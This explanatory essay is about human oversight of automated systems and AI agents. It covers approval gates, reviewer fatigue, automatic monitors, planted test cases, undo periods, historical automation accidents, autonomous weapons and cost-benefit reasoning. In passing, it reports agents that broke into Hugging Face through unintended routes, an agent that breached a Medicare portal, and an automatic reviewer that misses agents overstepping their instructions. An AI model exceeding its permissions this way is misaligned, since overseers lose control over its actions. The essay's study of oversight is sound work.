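Human supervision can satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not generally require a person to approve each action. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

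These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU passed an amendment postponing them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery.

Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight will be effective without giving evidence or saying clearly what effective oversight involves. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias, for example, is probably a weak safeguard on its own, because Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about problems with agents were, if anything, less careful. The competence and authority requirements are more useful, because an inspector can check whether a reviewer has the necessary training and the power to refuse.

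### Reviewing thousands of agents

Even a competent and attentive reviewer can examine only so many requests. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. The Mondaq article that proposed using programs to monitor agents says that keeping a person in the loop is impossible in the situations that most need one.

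Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each make 100 requests a day, and a person must approve every request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who were shown an action's likely consequences took a median of 33 seconds to decide. At that speed, reviewing 100,000 requests would take about 917 hours, or 115 people working eight hours each.

The usual reply is that people should approve only actions that are irreversible or could do serious damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company whose agents took 100,000 actions a day would have 800 irreversible ones, which one person could review in a little over seven hours. Developers seem to want a similar rule. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing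 critical, production or security-sensitive code.

The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide, because Anthropic used its own model to classify about a million separate actions and often could not see what happened afterwards. A reversible action can also do serious damage before anyone reverses it. Somebody still has to decide which actions count as high-impact, and that list can again miss hazards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used routes that nobody at OpenAI had meant to provide, so requiring human approval on the intended routes would not have stopped them.

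The reply still seems right for the many actions that people can list in advance, such as payments and deletions. The Mondaq article's argument is stronger where harm comes from many small steps by different agents, because a person may be unable to recognise the danger at any single step.

### Choosing which actions to review

Reviewing only the riskier actions saves time and makes each stop more likely to be justified. Suppose a filter flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and a person reviews only what it flags. The reviewer then sees about 10,000 actions, 90 of them harmful, instead of a million. With the same accuracy as before, the reviewer stops 72 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so roughly 1 stop in 4 prevents harm.

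However, 28 harmful actions now get through instead of 20. To bring that back down to 20, the reviewer would have to catch 89% of the harmful actions that the filter flags. A reviewer with far fewer requests may be more careful, but harmful actions would still make up less than 1% of those requests, and the people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets at a rate of 1%.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a version of this idea. It lets the agent read files without asking, and edit files within a project, because programmers can normally reverse those edits. An automatic reviewer checks riskier actions. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. At those rates, if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful,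 about 1 block in 50 would prevent harm.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user told the agent to "clean up" some work but had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This suggests that the program should look for danger and the person should say whether they wanted the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

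Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they probably give plans more thought. But they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent later departs from it.

### Two reviewers

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on who can stop an action. The table shows results for the same million actions and the same reviewers as before, assuming the reviewers make mistakes independently.

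| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped, out of 100 | Harmless actions stopped | Stops that prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 19,998 | 1 in 251 |
| Two reviewers, either can stop an action | 96 | 39,596 | 1 in 413 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to stop it | 64 | 400 | 1 in 7 |
| Two reviewers, a third decides if they disagree | 90 | 1,184 | 1 in 14 |
| Risk filter, then one reviewer | 72 | 200 | 1 in 4 |

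Having a third reviewer settle disagreements between the first two looks best among the arrangements without a filter, since it catches more harmful actions than one reviewer and causes far fewer false alarms. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian cancer-screening service, reads mammograms this way. In the example, the third reviewer reviews only about 4% of cases, but every action still needs two reviews.

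The benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on the two reviewers making independent errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because another study found that a second reader did reduce the low-prevalence effect. Two reviewers who see the same uninformative prompt will probably approve the same bad action, so a second reviewer should be most useful if they have different information or expertise from the first.

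### Planted test cases

If people miss harmful actions because they rarely see one, an organisation can add fake ones to the actions they review. Many countries already do this in airports, where a computer adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screeners when they have found one of these images.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among 11 or 12 letter Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 extra trials, each followed by feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials were spread through the task and all contained a T. The other students got them in a single block, and half of those trials contained a T. Both methods increased the share of real targets that students found, with almost no rise in false alarms.

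In a second experiment, students searched for two different targets and improved most on the one that appeared more often in the planted trials. Planted cases therefore have to resemble the real danger. A company could plant commands that delete databases or leak passwords, but this would probably not help reviewers notice a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

Chen and Howe compared planted cases with double reading, using simplified images and keeping the workload about the same. With planted cases, one person instead of two viewed each real image, and searchers spent the time saved on planted images. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. Chen and Howe concluded that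 they could not recommend a clinical trial. However, each experiment had only about 14 initial searchers, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Planted cases measure how well an approval gate works, so they are useful even if they do not improve reviewers' attention. An organisation that never tests its reviewers may not discover that they catch only 14% of dangerous commands until a command they missed does damage.

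### Previews of the consequences

A preview shows the reviewer what an action will do, as well as what the agent wants to run. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, each of whom used one of four displays to judge 12 requests. People approved 55% of the harmful requests with an ordinary prompt, 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full history of what the agent had done. Approval was lowest, at 24%, with the fourth display, which contained the same facts as the third but summarised their combined effect, for example that a file came from raw invoice rows.

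Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of those two displays.

Previews also increased the median decision time from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the summary, and the share of harmless requests that people wrongly refused from 8% to 14%. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 refusal in 1,900 would prevent harm with either display. That estimate is probably too harsh, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which would make people more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. Less suspicious reviewers might also catch far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did.

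### Undo periods

An undo period lets an action go ahead but keeps it reversible for a time. For example, an email program can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. Nobody has to approve anything in advance, so an undo period does not add to approval fatigue. It also helps with failures that no reviewer would have recognised, because the person can judge the result instead of the request.

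The undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a problem. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, so a 30-day undo period would have ended too soon. The agent must also not have permission to delete the backup copies. Some harm cannot be undone, such as a leak of information that somebody has already read.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were firm limits, visible behaviour or reversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts should say whether people can recover from an action. Neither study measured how much harm an undo period prevents, so the case for one rests mainly on reasoning. That reasoning is fairly strong for deletions and edits, because a saved copy can restore what was lost even if every reviewer made the same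 mistake.

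## Human supervision of running systems

Supervision, in which a person watches a system as it acts, avoids the delays and most of the interruptions of an approval gate. But the person may have nothing to do for months, and then have to understand a failure and take control within minutes or seconds.

### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that better automation can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate. Automation also removes the easy work on which operators used to practise.

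An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched an automated plant for a long time may have lost this skill. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

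Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. If a plant has four serious faults a year and five operators share them equally, each operator handles one about every 15 months. If automation deals with 90% of the faults, that becomes one about every 12 and a half years.

The automation may still be worthwhile. If practised operators fail to control 5% of faults, the original plant has an accident about every five years. If unpractised operators fail three times as often, the automated plant has one about every 17 years. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a weak case against automation, but a good explanation of why the remaining failures are so hard to handle.

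Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

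### Attention and takeover time

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step a second and to report its occasional jumps of two steps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that.

Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge claims that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. "Impossible" is too strong, since Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. But a 25% miss rate is too high for a system that relies on one person noticing one signal, and real failures are much rarer than Mackworth's jumps.

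Even with an alarm, somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without thinking about them. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor unusual changes as well as correct them.

She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airport screening mostly avoids this problem, since the computer notifies screeners when they have found a planted image.

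After a person notices a problem, they need more time to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of automated driving, most of which measured how long people took to start steering or braking after a warning. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 54 metres in 2.7 seconds.

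Drivers take longer to take back control from an automated car when nothing seems urgent. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), the median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Drivers also start steering before they regain full control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

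Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If a failure takes only a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the damage would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

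### Petrov and the Soviet missile warning

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

An American missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the Soviet Union, so Petrov had only a few minutes to give useful advice. The decision to launch belonged to the Soviet leadership, who would have had to make it quickly if he had confirmed the attack.

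Petrov knew several things the warning system did not take into account. The United States had more than a thousand land-based missiles and was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Radar operators had also detected nothing, though any missiles would still have been out of radar range.

This kind of background knowledge can matter more than the computer's confidence. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. An alarm is then about 100 times more likely to be false than real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the odds that the alarm is false rise to about 10,000 to 1. A designer could program the system to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learnt the rule could exploit it.

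Petrov's single success is weak evidence that a human should always supervise such systems, though many people cite it as proof. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, one success is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. People also remember this case because Petrov was right. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds of a false alarm at about 50–50 and was sure only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. He also thought that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

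### Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

A UK Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, possibly because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

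The crew had the final say, but the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little independent information, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their approval therefore added little to the computer's assessment.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 jet and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to get ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Somebody had to step in to prevent this launch, whereas the Tornado would have survived if the Patriot crew had done nothing.

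A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot air-defence system had performed well against Iraqi missiles. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights among some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly plane, so even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. The task force judged that Patriot's highly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions in Iraq, and it wanted operators to have more control.

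### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated system was driving at about 44 miles per hour, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

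The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system predicted that a bicycle would be in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around it. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system sounded an alert only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also began to slow the car gently.

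Uber had designed the system not to brake at full strength if a crash was unavoidable, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 miles per hour instead of 39. The lower figure assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, but they take time to do so. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking and collision warning that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them.

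The operator was the main safeguard, but she had been looking down at her phone. Transport Topics reported from the NTSB's hearing that she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop the car. It could stop from that speed in about 22 metres with full braking, so an operator who took 2.5 seconds to react could have stopped it if they noticed the woman about 3.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for failing to supervise its operators or guard against "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works.

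### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes were flying at 36,000 feet and had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two planes are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

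The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minutes in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

1. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning 128 seconds before the collision. He tried to phone Zurich, which was controlling both planes, but could not get through.
2. The Zurich controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend.
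3. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
4. The Boeing's pilot obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction.
5. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not hear them.

A second pilot on the Tupolev twice pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The operator's manual forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Nobody had made clear which rule applied when the two conflicted.

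The controller had worse information than TCAS. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not show the TCAS instructions. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning and his main phone lines. He was also doing the work of several people at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

The case shows that pilots need a shared rule about whether to follow the controller or TCAS, more than it shows that they should trust the machine over the human, as people often conclude. Following the controller was fatal because one crew obeyed him while the other obeyed TCAS. The planes collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS was still the better choice for both crews to follow because it could coordinate both planes.

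| Case | Time available | What the people knew | If nobody acted | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | A few minutes to give advice | Five reported missiles, no radar confirmation, doubts about a new system | An unchallenged warning for the leadership to judge | Soviet leadership |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | A missile symbol and no reply to an identity check | The battery would not fire | The Patriot crew |
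| Uber, 2018 | 5.6 seconds from detection; 0.2 from the alert | The road ahead, if the operator looked at it | The car continued, then slowed gently at the last moment | The operator |
| Überlingen, 2002 | 43 seconds from the controller's order; about 35 from TCAS's | Two contradictory instructions | The planes would stay at the same height | The pilots, under contradictory rules |

In the Soviet case, Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew from other sources. The Patriot crew had almost nothing to compare with the computer's classification. The Tupolev's crew had two sources, but no time to work out why they disagreed. Human supervisors need independent information, enough time to use it, and a rule agreed beforehand for what to do when sources conflict.

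### Taking people out of fast control

After the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. On most aircraft, pilots still fly the manoeuvre by hand. At Überlingen, the Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot and began his descent about two seconds after the TCAS instruction, but took another 12 seconds to reach the required rate. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre itself.

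The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes over if the plane is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness and could not have responded to a warning.

Manheim and Homewood give a fuel-injection pump as an example of a system that works too quickly for anyone to oversee. Engineers can remove people from its decisions because the task is narrow, and they can specify the relevant conditions and build in limits. Manheim and Homewood argue that this approach fails when the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system may do.

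Even a narrow automatic control can be dangerous if its information is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX jets repeatedly pushed their noses down because a single sensor on each plane gave false readings. The pilots could not counter the software in time, and 346 people died. An automatic response therefore needs a reliable way to detect bad data, and pilots need an easy way to switch it off.

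Driverless taxis are a harder test, because city streets are much less predictable than a plane's distance from the ground. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, has reported safety results for more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 82% fewer. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

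This is strong evidence that, on those streets, the cars are safer without anyone at the wheel. The figures come from the company, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Analysts cited by Quartz object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results may therefore not apply in snow, on country roads or in cities new to Waymo.

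Waymo's cars have also still driven too few miles to show reliably how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over Waymo's total of 270 million. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total would fall slightly short of that standard even if its cars had never been in a fatal crash.

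Average crash rates are also a poor measure of the risk of failures that affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street because the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo said its cars could cross junctions by themselves when the lights were out but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests had created a backlog. The remote team was large enough for an ordinary day but could not handle so many requests at once. The stopped cars did not crash, but they blocked traffic.

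### Why keep a person?

Human supervisors are useful partly because situations arise that no designer planned for. A person can notice that a procedure does not fit, as Petrov did, even without knowing what has gone wrong. But this ability is limited when the person has only seconds to respond or sees only what the failing system displays.

People may also understand the context of a decision better than machines do. A weapon can recognise a tank but fail to detect that its crew is trying to surrender. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that circumstances can change after a weapon is launched, and that pairing people with machines may not be enough to prevent accidents. In aerospace, more autonomy has sometimes increased operators' workload and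 left them less aware of what the system was doing.

Another reason for human supervision is accountability, since victims and courts can question the person in charge. But the person nearest to an accident may be blamed for it despite having had little power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

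One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at controlling a plane by hand at high altitude.

The Uber case fits her idea only partly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had created many of the conditions for the crash, but the operator had full control of the car and would probably have had time to use it if she had been watching the road.

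After the Überlingen mid-air collision, a man who had lost his wife and children in it killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air navigation company, three of them managers, so in that case some responsibility fell on the people who had allowed one controller to work alone. An organisation that wants human supervision to provide accountability has to record who chose the staffing, the alarms and the time limits, as well as who was on duty.

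### AI agents as first responders

Software companies now face the same choice when their services fail. They usually keep engineers "on call", meaning an automatic alert can wake them at night to fix a problem. In 2026, the software engineer Boris Tane argued in *On-Call is Now Theatre* that AI agents could do most of this work. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", handing over the evidence it had collected. Tane has started a company based on this idea.

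Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied that agents will probably fix many problems successfully. He worries about incidents that an agent cannot fix and makes worse by trying, with a person joining only after the agent's attempts have failed. That person then has to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself, and may have to contend with further changes as the agent keeps making them.

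Hochstein also argues that people can predict their colleagues' behaviour much better than an agent's. He points to the agents that broke into Hugging Face and pursued their goals in ways no reasonable employee would. He expects more capable agents to behave in more complex ways, which would make them harder to understand. That is plausible, but a more capable agent could also explain its actions better and make fewer failed attempts.

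Tane has a good argument for speed. An agent can start work within seconds, whereas an engineer has to wake up and open a laptop. If 95 of 100 incidents a year are routine, letting an agent fix them would spare customers a lot of disruption and engineers a lot of lost sleep. But with ten engineers sharing the remaining five, each would handle an incident only about once every two years. This is Bainbridge's problem again, because the engineers would have little practice and would face the hardest incidents.

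The main question is whether an agent can recognise when a task is beyond its ability. The evidence so far favours Hochstein's view, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were no better than older ones at identifying their own wrong answers on one benchmark. Automatic repair can also do harm, as it did in the AWS outage when it removed working equipment.

A company could keep most of the speed without relying on the agent's judgement. For example, it could let the agent restart a single server but not delete data, and automatically send the alert to a person if the service had not recovered within five minutes. The person would also need a switch that stops the agent without stopping the service. These limits would reduce the damage from failed repairs but would also prevent some successful ones.

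### Military rules

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The laws of war already require whoever uses these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

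The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement in advance, when deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against which kinds of target, so a person does not have to approve each attack.

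The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, including those that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They are exempt partly because such attacks can be very fast. A missile that appears 27 kilometres from a ship and travels at twice the speed of sound arrives in about 40 seconds, and several may arrive together.

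Nuclear weapons leave more time for a human decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't cover the automated warnings that inform the decision. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to go on may be in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

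Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

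Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It noted that 163 states supported negotiations in a UN vote the previous month. But a treaty would do little to limit the leading military powers' weapons if those powers refuse to join.

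A military objection to human control is that the delay it adds can weaken deterrence. If an enemy believes it can destroy a country's leaders or weapons before anyone decides to respond, it may be more tempted to attack. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving American leaders too little time. They proposed that the United States develop an automated system to direct its nuclear response.

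A faster response also makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose automatic retaliation would halve the annual chance of a deliberate attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would lower the overall risk of nuclear war only if it started one by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. A training program caused a serious false alarm in American warning systems in 1979, and a faulty computer chip caused another in 1980. Petrov rejected the false Soviet alarm in 1983.

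Deterrence also depends more on the certainty of retaliation than on its speed. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can respond hours after an attack, so its leaders do not have to act on an unconfirmed warning. The argument for automation is stronger for a country whose weapons or communications might not survive an attack. Even then, protecting them would give its leaders more time to decide, whereas an automatic launch would leave them none.

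## When a check is worth its cost

Even a check that works has costs. Reviewers take time, and they stop some good actions along with the bad ones. For a single action, a review pays if

p × q × L > c + f × V.

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. In addition, c is the cost of the review, f is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, and V is the value of a good action.

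Suppose again that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions but wrongly stops 2% of the rest. If a review costs $1 and a good action is worth $10, checking each action costs about $1.20 on average, including the value of good actions wrongly stopped. If a harmful action causes a loss of L, each review prevents an average loss of 0.00008 × L, so reviewing is worth its cost only if L is more than about $15,000.

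That threshold depends heavily on how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, it rises to about $88,000. The threshold depends even more on which actions they review. About 1 in 112 of the actions flagged by the risk filter described earlier is harmful, so reviewing flagged actions is worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than about $170.

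Checks also cost more when the good actions they wrongly stop are valuable. If each good action is worth $1,000, the threshold rises from $15,000 to $262,500. This assumes that a wrongly stopped action is lost permanently. If the user can ask again, V is only the cost of the delay.

### When nobody knows the numbers

The rule uses the average loss, which is hard to estimate when losses have a fat tail. Suppose that harmful actions cost at least $1,000, and that the chance of a loss above x is (1,000/x)^α. The average loss is then $1,000 × α/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1. An α of 1.1 gives an average of $11,000, which is too low to justify the review, while an α of 1.05 gives $21,000, which is high enough.

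The owner could hardly tell these two cases apart. Half of all losses are below about $1,900 in both. Even with 1,000 recorded losses, the standard error of an estimate of α would be about 0.035, so the owner could easily pick the wrong case. If α is 1 or less, the average loss under the model is infinite, although a real loss cannot exceed what there is to lose.

The probability of harm, p, may be just as uncertain. After 10,000 runs without harm, p could still be as high as 0.0003 under the 3/n rule. At that upper limit, the review is worth its cost if the potential loss is above $5,000. If p is one in a million, the loss has to exceed $1.5 million.

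In such cases, it can help to work out how low p must be before the review is no longer worth its cost. If a failure would cost $1 million, p must be below 1.5 in a million. To establish that from the record alone, the owner would need two million runs without a failure. An owner who has only 10,000 should probably keep the reviewer, unless there is other evidence that the system is safe.

### Why ruin is different

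A firm can recover from a large loss, but ruin ends the activity. Suppose that a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bankrupting its owner on each run. The chance of surviving 10,000 independent runs is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

The average can hide this. If each run earns $10 and bankruptcy would cost the firm its capital of $60,000, a run gains about $4 on average, but the firm has a 63% chance of going bankrupt within 10,000 runs. The average is misleading partly because L leaves out the profits a bankrupt firm can no longer earn. If those profits were worth $1 million, the average loss from bankruptcy would be $106 per run, compared with the $10 each run earns.

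A reviewer who catches 80% of the fatal errors raises the chance of surviving 10,000 runs to 82%. But after 50,000 runs the chance is back to 37%, because a check that always misses the same share of errors only postpones ruin. For the firm to have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk per run has to keep falling. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves after every 1,000 runs, the firm has about an 82% chance of never being ruined.

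### The precautionary principle

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue against using cost-benefit analysis for risks that could ruin a whole society or ecosystem. If people suspect that an action could cause such harm, and science cannot show with near-certainty that it is safe, they say its proponents should have to prove its safety before anyone goes ahead.

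They reason that the harm from ruin lasts forever, so it is effectively infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite benefit. They add that people who accept one small risk of ruin will accept the next one for the same reason, until one destroys them. This last step does not hold if the risks shrink quickly enough, as they do in the example above.

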